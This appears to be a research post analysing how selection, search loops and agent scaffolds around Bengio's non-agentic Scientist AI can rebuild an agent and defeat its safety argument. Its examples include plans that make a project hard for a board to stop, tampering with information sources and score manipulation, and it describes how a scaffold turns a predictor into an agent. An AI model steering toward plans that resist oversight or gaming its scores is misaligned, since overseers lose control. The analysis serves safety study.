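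*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of asking the system how to cure cancer. The system might return a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. The post argues that agents are better at research than the alternatives. If so, plans that use an agent will score well and rank at the top, and a user who follows the top-ranked plan will end up with an agent that LawZero didn't design.

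The July paper's safety argument shows why the ranking matters so much. Bengio and colleagues compare a difficult harmful outcome to a needle in a haystack. Finding it reliably takes a signal of how close one is to it, and their training method withholds any such signal from the Predictor. A score for predicted success is such a signal, and the user applies it after training has ended. One round of selection can find only outcomes that the sampler already produces about once in n draws, so it is a weaker search than the one Bengio and colleagues consider, but the score still guides it.

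The 2025 paper offers two defenses for plans. One is to ask questions about a hypothetical world in which the AI's output has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. This deals with self-fulfilling predictions but does little about the lock-in step, which would raise the factory's chance of success in both the hypothetical world and the real one. The other defense is the guardrail, which would block harmful plans and reject queries whose premise is too improbable, since such premises make loopholes more likely. If a premise needed a probability of at least one in a thousand, conditioning on it could make any answer at most a thousand times more likely, but keeping the best of a hundred answers could still multiply that answer's probability by up to a further hundred.

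Where the ranking happens depends on how developers build the system. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on assurance for AI systems, describes an arrangement in which an agentic scaffold proposes an action, such as deploying a software patch, and the Predictor estimates its likely benefits, harms and uncertainty before anyone carries it out. If the scaffold proposes many actions and picks the one with the highest estimated benefit, it is running a search with the Predictor's estimates as the score. The July design is stricter and lets the scaffold rank outputs by explicit, audited criteria, chiefly safety. If the company ranked its hundred factory plans by lowest estimated harm, and the estimates were good, the lock-in plans would rank last.

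### Experiments ranked by information gain

Experiments are also actions, but people usually choose them to learn something, which sounds safer than making a profit. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio described his idealized system as a theoretical scientist that only tries to understand data, and added that people could use it later to plan experiments. The 2025 paper proposes a separate experiment generator, also a GFlowNet, that would sample experiments with a probability that rises with their information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about which theory is true. Humans would then perform or simulate the experiments, and the new data would update the theories.

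Calculating the gain exactly would take too long for every experiment, so the designers would train a neural network to estimate it from simulated cases. Each case starts with a candidate experiment, then a theory drawn from the posterior, then an outcome drawn as if that theory were true. The network learns from the logarithm of a ratio, namely the probability of the outcome under the drawn theory divided by its probability averaged over all theories. The average of that logarithm is the information gain:

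information gain = average of log₂ [P(outcome given theory) / P(outcome)]

Before any tests at the chemical plant, the stable theory has a probability of 60% and the runaway theory 40%. The bench test, which is right 80% of the time, has an information gain of 0.27 bits. Running the full reactor at the higher temperature would settle the question, for a gain of 0.97 bits. It would also have a 40% chance of bursting the vessel, which information gain doesn't measure.

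If the generator can choose between the full run and 99 different bench tests equal in value to one another, and it samples in proportion to information gain, it proposes the full run about once in 28 draws. A laboratory that always runs the top-ranked experiment will start with the full run. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail on the generator to stop dangerous or unethical experiments, and a 40% risk should be easy to catch. But the laboratory now depends on that guardrail for its first experiment. Always taking the top choice also has a scientific drawback. If the laboratory runs experiments in batches, the ten highest-ranked may all test the same thing, and a second full run adds nothing once the first has settled the question. Random draws spread the effort more widely.

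The 2025 paper also warns that, in real-world experiments, the AI might tamper with the sources of information gain. The seriousness of this risk depends on the exact score. Under the formula above, breaking the reactor's thermometer gains nothing, because a broken thermometer gives the same reading under every theory. Stealing a competitor's confidential accident records could gain a lot, and the formula includes no penalty for the theft. If a laboratory instead ranked experiments by how predictable the reactor would be afterwards, dismantling the reactor would rank highest, because that is the surest way to make it predictable. The paper raises a similar concern about any system that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions.

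Its remedy is to exclude hacking from the scope of the experiment and to treat the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world. That seems sensible for a generator that proposes a few experiments at random. But with heavy selection, whether the remedy works depends on how well "hacking" is defined, because an informative experiment that falls just outside the definition will rank near the top.

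AutoDS, introduced in *Open-ended Scientific Discovery via Bayesian Surprise* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), already searches for informative results, though in a very safe setting. A language model proposes hypotheses about a dataset and writes code to test them, and the system looks for results that change the model's estimated belief. To measure that belief, the researchers ask the model several times whether a hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the result. If it answers "true" 2 times out of 10 before and 9 out of 10 after, their formula moves the estimated belief from 25% to 55%. A result counts as surprising if the belief crosses 50%, as it does here. A tree search then focuses more on lines of inquiry that have produced surprises.

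With a budget of 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, AutoDS found 5% to 29% more surprising results than its competitors, which included plain repeated sampling. About two-thirds of them also surprised human experts. The other third suggests that the score partly measures gaps in the model's knowledge. That mistake wasted few resources, because every experiment was a program run on a fixed dataset, with no laboratory work. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, running one test doesn't change the conditions for the next.

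*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes AI systems connected to automated laboratories. These systems generate hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and start again. A ranking rule in that loop would determine what happens to physical materials, possibly many times before a person looked at the results.

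### When selection does no harm

Suppose a mathematician draws 10,000 attempted proofs of a theorem and keeps one that a proof checker accepts. If one attempt in a thousand is valid, she will almost certainly find a valid proof, and selection will have made that about a thousand times as likely as it was in a single draw. This is as much selection pressure as in many of the dangerous examples, but it does no harm. The cost bound for best-of-n agrees, since if reading a proof does no harm, the bound for 10,000 draws is zero.

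Two conditions make this selection harmless. First, the score measures exactly what the mathematician wants to know, because the checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before. Second, the output has few side effects, because a proof does nothing until someone reads it.

Meeting only one condition can still leave plenty of room for harm. A company can measure its bank balance to the cent, but a plan that maximizes the balance may do a great deal of damage. The theory that the plant manager kept was only text, but it was dangerous because she had chosen it by the wrong score and other people relied on it. Programs are an intermediate case, because a checker can prove that a program sorts every list correctly even if it also deletes the user's files. Selecting among verified programs is as safe as selecting among proofs only if the proof covers everything the program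 does, or if the user runs the program where it can't affect anything else.

LawZero's own design relies on this kind of selection. Fornasiere and colleagues allow the generator to produce misleading arguments because a neutral estimator will evaluate them. But the estimator returns approximate probabilities, so it is less exact than a proof checker. The generator's arguments may also concern medicine or politics, where a mistake can lead people to do something harmful.

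Even a proof checker can verify only the formal statement it receives. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes using non-AI methods to check proofs about the systems an AI designs, but acknowledges that any proof of safety depends on a model of the world. For example, a proof that a reactor design can't overheat is about the equations that describe the reactor. An error in those equations may not matter if engineers sample one design and prove it safe. But if they sample a million designs and keep the cheapest one with a valid proof, they may well choose one that is cheap because the equations leave out the way it fails.

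## Search loops and agent scaffolds built around a sampler

The business owner with a thousand plans selects once, but engineers who want better results often keep going. They show the winning candidate to the model, ask for improvements, score those, and repeat for many rounds. The model doesn't change, but each sample now moves the output much further from the base distribution than it would with a single selection.

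### The loop step by step

Suppose a delivery company wants a program that plans short routes for its vans. An engineer writes a scaffold that does the following:

1. Ask the sampler for ten route-planning programs.
2. Run each program on last month's deliveries and record the total distance.
3. Keep the program with the shortest total and discard the other nine.
4. Put that program and its distance into the next query, and ask for ten better versions.
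5. Return to step 2, and stop when the budget runs out.

The sampler answers each query separately and needs no goal or memory, because the scaffold stores the best program and supplies the goal by ranking programs by distance.

Step 4 separates the loop from best-of-n by starting each round from the last winner. Without it, ten rounds of ten draws would amount to one round of a hundred, because every round would start from the same question. Each new query changes the distribution the sampler draws from, so by the tenth round the sampler may be writing programs it would almost never produce from the original question.

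### Why repetition matters more than the number of samples

Suppose a user builds a ten-step plan one step at a time. At each stage she draws ten possible next steps and keeps the highest-scoring one, which takes a hundred draws in all. She could instead draw a hundred complete plans and keep the highest-scoring one.

Choosing the best of ten samples at each step makes any particular step at most ten times as likely. The probability of a whole plan is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it, so these ratios multiply. Over ten steps, selection can make a plan up to ten billion times as likely. KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so it adds across steps, to 10 × 1.40, or about 14 nats. Choosing the best of a hundred complete plans makes any particular plan at most 100 times as likely, and the divergence is about 3.6 nats.

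The table below shows two more consequences. The average score is given in standard deviations above an ordinary plan's score, assuming that step scores are normally distributed and add up to the plan's score. For the last column, suppose that a tenth of the possible steps at each stage make the project harder for the company's board to stop, and that these steps score highest. A plan with such a step at all ten stages has a base probability of one in ten billion.

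| Method | Steps drawn | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Average score | Chance that all ten steps are hard to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 whole plans | 100 | 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | At most 1 in a billion |
| Best of 100 whole plans | 1,000 | 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | At most 1 in 100 million |
| Best of 10 at each of 10 steps | 100 | 10 billion | 14.0 | 4.9 | 1.4% |

The last row needs no more text from the sampler than the first. At each stage, the best of ten draws is a hard-to-stop step 65% of the time, so the chance of getting such a step at all ten stages is about 1.4%. If the user draws thirty steps at each stage instead of ten, that chance rises to 65%.

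She would need to draw about a million whole plans to reach an average score of 4.9. Best-of-1,000,000 can make a plan at most a million times as likely, whereas the stepwise method can make it ten billion times as likely. So for the same gain in score, the stepwise method's bound on hidden harm is about ten thousand times looser.

One of the two assumptions behind these figures is that the selections are independent, so a choice at one step leaves a full range of options at the next. If the first step is to sign a contract that fixes the design, the builder and the schedule, the later steps offer few real alternatives. Selecting among them adds little, and the total divergence stays well below 14 nats.

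The other assumption, which is often false, is that the score of each step predicts the final result. In chess, a player who always makes the move that captures the most valuable piece will lose to anyone who thinks ahead. If the correlation between a step's score and its real contribution is only 0.5, the gain in the final result falls by half, to about 2.4 standard deviations. That is slightly less than the gain from choosing the best of a hundred whole plans, provided the user can score whole plans accurately. If the correlation is zero, selection doesn't improve the final result, but it still moves the output 14 nats from the base distribution.

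Good step scores are hard to write by hand, which has limited this kind of search outside games and programming. A working Scientist AI could make them much easier to get, because after each step the scaffold could query the Predictor for the probability that a plan starting this way will succeed. The more accurate the Predictor is, the better the second assumption holds.

The route-planning loop is harder to analyze because each round rewrites the whole program and changes the query, but improvements can accumulate in the same way. If a good program needs ten improvements, and each appears in about one draw in ten once the earlier ones are in place, a loop that keeps every improvement will find all ten after roughly a hundred draws. Sampling the finished program directly might take billions.

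### Feeding back what happened in the world

The route planner tests its candidates on old records, so no van is affected until someone installs the winning program. A scaffold becomes an agent when it carries out the model's answers and feeds the results back to the model. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues warn that a program could convert the Scientist AI into an agent this way, by repeatedly querying it about what an agent would do to reach a goal. They add that including the system's own outputs and new observations in the next query would let it update its knowledge between calls.

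At the delivery company, such a program might keep a text file with the goal of cutting costs by a fifth, followed by every action so far and its result. It sends the file to the Scientist AI and asks what an agent with this goal would do next. The answer might be to email the depot manager and ask for next week's bookings. The program sends the email, adds the reply to the file and asks again.

Bengio and colleagues designed the Scientist AI to start fresh with every query because they think an agent usually needs a persistent state, where it keeps its goals and tracks its situation. In the delivery example, the text file serves as that state even though the Scientist AI retains nothing between calls, because the program supplies the file's contents each time.

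This agent can take one sampled answer per turn without ranking anything, and the request for what a goal-seeking agent would do already favors useful actions. Ranking is easy to add. The program could request ten actions, use the Predictor to find which is most likely to lead to the goal, and carry out that one. Ten turns of this would be the stepwise selection in the last row of the table.

A program that acts in the world can't test all ten actions and discard nine, as the route planner does, because it can't unsend an email. It has to choose by prediction, so an error in the prediction can do harm before anyone notices it. But it sees the result of each action before it chooses the next, so it doesn't have to predict all ten steps in advance, which should make its later choices more accurate.

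The 2025 proposal includes safeguards against a hidden agent inside the Scientist AI that tries to work out its situation from the query. It advises users to leave any reference to the AI out of their queries or, if they can't, to specify that the AI is cut off from the world. These precautions may help against accidents, but a user who wants an agent writes the queries and can ignore the precautions.

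Bengio and colleagues suggest a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails attached, as a good starting point when they discuss how society might get stronger guarantees about powerful agents. Their research cycle is also a loop, since each experiment's results update the theories used to propose the next one. This loop is milder than the delivery agent because the system samples experiments at random and people carry them out, but a laboratory in a hurry could change both of these practices.

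### Loops that engineers already run

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025, runs something very like the route-planning loop. The user supplies a description of the problem, a first program and an evaluator that scores programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to alter some of the better ones, producing new candidates. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked programs that work correctly go back into the database. The system also preserves some variety, for example by evolving several populations separately, so that near-copies of an early high-scoring program don't fill the database.

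The idea goes back to DeepMind's FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) writes that AlphaEvolve uses the same basic idea but adds significant technical extensions. He counts four mathematical problems on which FunSearch succeeded and thirteen for AlphaEvolve, plus variants of matrix multiplication and a handful of practical problems at Google.

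AlphaEvolve found a rule for scheduling work in Google's data centers. Google had been using the rule for over a year when DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, and the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve also sped up an important piece of code in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write its proposals, so it has slightly sped up the training of its own generator.

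Outsiders can now build such loops too. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes a service in which Google's engine picks parent programs and generates new versions, while customers build the controller and evaluation loop on their own side and so decide what the search optimizes. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source alternative that can run on openly available models and that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several other similar systems, including OpenEvolve and EvoX (March 2026). If a company released a Scientist AI, users would probably connect it to one of these programs fairly soon.

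Guiding the search is still difficult for users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

Google's Co-Scientist applies the same approach to research hypotheses, which a program can't score by running them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of several components that all use Gemini. One proposes hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third compares them in a tournament that gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. A fourth then rewrites hypotheses to improve them, and feedback from the tournament guides later proposals. Scientists set the research goal and can add ideas or criticism along the way.

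Tournaments can use the same generator for quite different goals. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolved debate strategies for language models in two tournaments with the same debate rules, pairing scheme and number of rounds. One rated strategies by how often they won debates, and the other by how well the debaters reached correct answers together. A user could rate a Scientist AI's explanations the first way to select for persuasiveness without altering the sampler.

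### How much the loop adds

A loop's success might come from the loop itself or simply from the large number of samples. The clearest comparison comes from AutoDS (also known as AutoDiscovery), a system that searches datasets for surprising results. Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the same model, measure of surprise and budget. The methods differed in how earlier results influenced the next proposal.

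Repeated sampling ignored earlier results. A linear method showed the model up to a hundred of the most recent results but didn't choose among them. Three kinds of tree search selected which earlier hypotheses to build on. The greedy version always continued from the most successful one, and beam search kept the best eight of every 64. AutoDS used Monte Carlo tree search, which also gives credit to branches that it has rarely tried. It continues from the branch with the highest value of

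share of surprising results + C × √(2 ln N / n)

where n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to its parent, and C sets how much the search explores. Suppose the parent has had 100 visits. Branch A has produced 20 surprises in 50 visits, and branch B has produced one in five. With C = 1, A gets 0.83 and B gets 1.56, so the search tries B, although its record is worse. With C = 0, the search is greedy and stays with A.

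All three tree searches found more surprising results than repeated sampling or the linear method. AutoDS did best on 17 of the 21 datasets, and its rate of discovery barely fell as the budget ran down, while the other methods slowed. The linear method received feedback from earlier results but, unlike the tree searches, did not choose which ones to build on. Feedback alone was not enough to match the tree searches.

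AutoDS's lead of at most 29% and the much larger ratios in the table measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues counted all the surprising results among 500 attempts, so no method could win by a factor of a million. A count also doesn't measure how unlikely the most extreme result would have been without the loop.

They also changed the reward while keeping the tree search the same. When the search used the model's direct answers about whether a hypothesis was surprising, instead of the measured change in belief, the share of results that surprised human judges fell from about two-thirds to 11%. The sixfold difference therefore came from the reward.

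The evidence about AlphaEvolve's loop is thinner. *AlphaEvolve*, a summary by the software company Composio, describes an ablation study, in which DeepMind removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The test problems were finding faster ways to multiply matrices and the question of how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Performance fell without the evolutionary loop, but it also fell with weaker language models or less context in the prompts.

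Co-Scientist's results look stronger by its own ratings than by human ones. Gottweis and colleagues divided its running time on 203 research goals into ten equal parts and found that the Elo ratings of the best hypotheses, which the system calculates itself, rose with no sign of levelling off. When experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst, Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the four-system average of 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues caution that this evaluation was small. However, in their ablation study, repeated refinement substantially improved the hypotheses.

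Laboratory tests give some independent support. Oncologists chose five drugs from Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukemia, and three of them inhibited leukemia cells. The experts then picked three drugs from a second list, limited to drugs with no earlier evidence of working against the disease, and one worked. That drug, KIRA6, was 18 times as potent against one leukemia cell line as against a non-leukemia control line, but it was less potent against two other leukemia lines than against the control. These are useful leads, but the researchers didn't test a matching set of drugs from outside the top ranks, and the results can't separate the contributions of the tournament, the experts' choices, and Gemini's first suggestions.

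A system with only one round of selection can also do very well. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a solver for visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. It draws up to 29 candidate solutions from three language models, working with text, images or code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates' reasoning and pick the two answers the test allows. In February 2026 the solver led the official leaderboard with 72.9%, against 54.2% for the best single model.

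The judges could select a correct answer that most candidates had missed. On one puzzle, twelve candidates agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another, and only one was right, but the judges included its answer among their two guesses. On a public set of 167 test cases, they solved seven more than a majority vote would have. They still missed 17 cases in which at least one candidate was correct, so better judges could have solved more with the same samples.

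Land also tried feeding the results of one pass into the next and dropped the idea. When the model first wrote a hint and then used it to solve the puzzle, the candidates became too similar. He observed this during development and did not compare the two approaches with equal computing budgets, so it was not a proper test. Still, it points to a risk of loops. Each round builds on what the last one kept, so later rounds may only refine a mistake. AlphaEvolve's separate populations and AutoDS's credit for neglected branches both reduce that risk.

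Land's system still contained small loops, because it produced some candidates by writing code, running it and correcting it. The official test used a privacy setting that disabled these loops, and the score was about three points lower than on the public puzzles. But the official test also used different puzzles and was disrupted by connection failures, so the missing loops may explain only part of the gap.

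### How far this evidence applies to a Scientist AI

The generators in all these systems are language models, which learn to imitate text and often get further training through reinforcement learning. None of them is a Bayesian sampler, so the experiments show what a loop adds to a generator but not how a Scientist AI would behave inside one. The stepwise calculation applies to either kind of generator if its assumptions hold, but the measured gains may not apply to a Scientist AI.

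A Scientist AI might work better in a loop than today's models do. Land's candidates often gave the same wrong answer, and Agarwal and colleagues report that repeated sampling from a language model does not easily produce varied hypotheses. LawZero's sampler is meant to cover all the plausible explanations, which would also give a selector more alternatives. That makes a rare plan with a very high score more likely to turn up, and a loop can then build on it.

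The way a scaffold writes the winner into the next query could matter more for a Scientist AI than for a language model. The system in the 2025 design stops averaging over theories when the question explicitly assumes one. If a scaffold at the chemical plant writes the winning stable theory into the next query as an assumption, the estimated risk of an explosion falls from 40% to zero in every later round. Each of the Predictor's answers would be correct under the assumption that the reactor is stable. A more careful scaffold would write only that an earlier round had proposed the stable theory, so the Predictor could still give weight to the runaway theory.

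## What happens when the score is wrong

Ranking works well when the score is right, but real scores contain errors. A plan moves up the list when its score overestimates its profit and down when its score underestimates it, so the top plan is more likely than the others to have a score that is too high.

### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose every plan the business owner draws would earn exactly $100,000, and her profit estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $30,000. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high, the highest of a hundred about 2.5, and the highest of a thousand about 3.2. If she picks the plan with the highest estimate, she will on average expect about $146,000 from ten plans,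 $175,000 from a hundred or $197,000 from a thousand, but she will earn $100,000.

Plans usually do differ in quality, and then part of the apparent gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the split for a simple case. If the score is the true value plus an independent normal error, and the true values are normal too, then

real share of the gain = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

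If true profits have a standard deviation of $40,000 and the scoring errors have one of $30,000, then on average 64% of a plan's apparent advantage is real. The best-scoring of a thousand plans looks $162,000 better than average but is actually $104,000 better. The owner will earn less than the score predicted, but she was still right to pick that plan. With errors like these, drawing more samples always increases the real gain on average, and ten thousand plans would raise it to $123,000.

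The errors may also be larger for some plans than for others. Suppose half the plans are familiar, with an error of $10,000, and half are unusual, with an error of $60,000. Out of a thousand plans, an unusual one almost always ranks first, because only unusual plans are overestimated by enough to reach the top. That plan is really about $67,000 better than average, while the top-ranked familiar plan would have been $118,000 better than average. Selection therefore favors the plans that are scored least accurately, and a Scientist AI could supply many of them because it is meant to cover every plausible kind of answer.

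### Rare, very large errors

Under a normal distribution, an error of ten standard deviations practically never happens. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are rare but still occur. Suppose the owner's estimates are exact, except that for one plan in a thousand a spreadsheet bug adds a random amount between $1 million and $10 million to the estimate. The table compares this case with the normal errors above. In both cases, true profits have a standard deviation of $40,000, and gains are measured relative to an average plan, in thousands of dollars.

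| Plans drawn | Apparent gain, normal errors | Real gain, normal errors | Real gain, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77 | 49 | 61 |
| 100 | 125 | 80 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 162 | 104 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 193 | 123 | 2 |

With a hundred plans, the owner seldom draws one that the bug affects, and she does better with her nearly perfect score than with the noisy one. With a thousand, there is a 63% chance that an affected plan ranks first, and its true profit is only average. The best number to draw is about 150. She would probably notice the error if a corner shop had a projected profit of $5 million, but a program that automatically carries out the top-ranked plan would go ahead with it.

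If the errors are heavy-tailed and unbounded, the top estimate rises quickly as she draws more samples, while the best true profit rises only slowly. Eventually the winner depends only on the errors, and the real gain shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But if a few inventions are worth vastly more than the rest and the errors are normally distributed, nearly all of the gain at the top is real.

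Scoring errors unrelated to a plan's true quality can make selection useless, but they can't make the winner worse, on average, than a plan drawn at random. That happens only if something harmful raises a plan's score. In the factory example, the score was the probability of success, and the contract that stopped the board from cancelling raised it.

### Experiments with reward models

Researchers need many human judgments to measure how selection affects the true quality of answers, and those judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, a network that scores answers, in place of human judges. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then drew many answers from a GPT-3 model, kept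 the one that the proxy scored highest, and checked its gold score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain from best-of-n follows

R = d × (a − b × d)

Here a measures how much selection helps at the start, and b measures how quickly further selection reduces that benefit. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 draws, and disappears at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. The researchers chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

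Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat guessing. The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered much less. Answers from a 6-billion-parameter model peaked at almost the same KL divergence as those from a 1.2-billion one, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, but the result suggests that a better sampler doesn't make up for a poor score. Reinforcement learning peaked at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n, so a KL limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

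Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because under them the true score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extreme answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops improving quality. Yet every answer in the best-of-n experiments came from the same kind of model that wrote the training pairs, so selection could favor answers the proxy scored wrongly even if none of them was unusual.

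Gao and colleagues' formula may not hold for much more capable systems, which they warn might manipulate the score on purpose. The models they studied were too weak to do this. A Scientist AI should have no such purpose. But if a person scores the samples, a large enough set may well contain a few texts that happen to be misleadingly persuasive, and she will pick those.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods well, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

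Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. As they increased the training data from 600 comparisons to 300,000, this peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The pattern held when they randomly changed a third of the training labels. The exact shape is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The law also covers only the height of the peak, so a developer can't use it to predict how far quality falls at larger n.

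Their theory gives a reason for the slow growth. In a simplified model where true quality is normal, they proved that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the second quantity, the data contain too little information to separate better answers from worse ones, and further selection can't raise this limit. Because of the square root and the logarithm, doubling the limit that comes with a thousand relevant comparisons would take about eight trillion.

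Aouad and colleagues also plotted the gold scores for four of the prompts. In all four, bad answers fell further below the average than good answers rose above it. If quality has a ceiling like this and scoring errors do not, answers with large errors in their favor will reach the top of the ranking fairly easily.

### Tests that accept wrong answers

Instead of ranking samples, programmers often sample programs from a language model until one passes a set of tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies what happens when the tests sometimes accept a faulty program. Resampling doesn't make a faulty program less likely to pass, so accuracy has a limit that no amount of computing can raise.

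If a model writes a correct program 10% of the time, and the tests accept 10% of its faulty ones, then out of 1,000 attempts about 100 correct programs and 90 faulty ones will pass. A program that passes therefore has about a 53% chance of being correct, no matter how many attempts the model makes. A stronger model that is right 60% of the time does better with a single attempt and no tests. On two standard sets of programming problems, Stroebl and colleagues found that the rate of false passes was strongly related to a model's accuracy on a single attempt, and they concluded that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a sufficiently strong one.

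Extra attempts can also do harm by letting more faulty programs through. Suppose a model solves 60 problems on 70% of its attempts, and the tests for those problems catch all its mistakes. It can never solve another 40 problems, but each attempt at them has a 5% chance of passing the tests. Three attempts per problem give about 58 correct programs and 6 faulty ones. Ten attempts give 60 correct and 16 faulty, and a hundred give 60 correct and 40 faulty. If a faulty program does as much harm as a correct one does good, three attempts are best. Stroebl and colleagues likewise found that the best number of attempts was often below ten.

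A mathematician with a proof checker doesn't face this limit, but most questions people would ask a Scientist AI have no such checker.

### Selecting for the Predictor's mistakes

Suppose a company asks the Scientist AI's Predictor for the chance that each sampled plan will succeed, and carries out the plan with the highest estimate. The accuracy claims in the July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues rest on Assumption 4.13. Under this assumption, as training continues, the share of queries received in use on which the Predictor's answer differs noticeably from the true posterior shrinks towards zero. Bengio and colleagues add in Remark 4.15 that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries. They compare these cases with well-established scientific theories that fail when an experiment reaches untested conditions.

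Suppose the Predictor gives accurate estimates of between 60% and 90% for ordinary plans, but for one plan in 10,000 it gives 97% when the true posterior is 30%. A company that checks one random plan has a 0.01% chance of drawing an overrated one. If it draws a thousand plans and takes the one with the highest estimate, the chance of choosing an overrated plan is 9.5%, and with ten thousand plans it is 63%, because any overrated plan in the sample scores higher than all the ordinary ones. The Predictor is still accurate on 9,999 queries out of 10,000, so the case is compatible with the assumption.

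More training should make such mistakes rarer. But the assumption doesn't include a rate, so a developer can't use it to work out how many draws are safe. In a search loop, some queries are also built on earlier winners, so mistakes could be more common in use than in the developer's tests.

Aminian and colleagues study a softened best-of-n, in which a setting controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. At the weakest setting, their measure of error equals the average squared error of the score. As the setting rises, the measure grows toward the square of the largest error on any output. A small average error is therefore much less reassuring when someone takes the best of a million samples than when they take the first one.

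In LawZero's safety argument, Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor will make mistakes, but argue that training is very unlikely to produce one whose mistakes combine to cause a specified harm. They bound this probability by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training loss, and the second is the factor by which training can raise that share. They expect this factor to be small because nothing in training favors dangerous Predictors.

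Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose replies the Predictor checks. Seriously harming 100 users might require the Predictor to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^(−20,000). They offer this figure only to illustrate scale.

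That calculation holds the replies fixed and estimates how many Predictors would misjudge all of them. A selector instead uses one ordinary Predictor to go through many replies. Suppose the chatbot's developer drafts 1,000 replies at each of the 10,000 turns and sends the one the Predictor rates most helpful, and that 1% of the drafts are harmful replies that the Predictor mistakes for the most helpful ones. If the drafts are independent, the chance that a harmful reply goes out at every turn is about 65%. With one draft per turn, it would be 10^(−20,000) again. Even if the Predictor's mistakes are scattered at random, the ranking can select one at every turn.

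LawZero keeps this signal out of training, but ranking the samples brings it back, and it can also steer selection toward the Predictor's mistakes. This is an inference from the July paper, and it doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. But a company could read the theorem as covering the whole product when it covers only the Predictor.

The design allows a scaffold to prefer the candidate with the lowest predicted probability of harm, but this rule doesn't remove the problem either. Choosing the lowest of many estimates creates the same kind of bias as choosing the highest, so the winner will on average be more dangerous than its estimate. The ranking is still worth using if the errors are independent of the true risk, because the winner will then be no worse on average than a random candidate.

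The winning plan is more likely to have been scored wrongly when good plans are rare. If one plan in 10,000 is mistakenly given a 97% chance of success, and one in a hundred really has that chance, about 1% of winners will be mistakes. For a goal so ambitious that only one plan in a million really has that chance, about 99% will be. The danger is therefore greatest for ambitious goals, where people also have the most reason to draw many samples.

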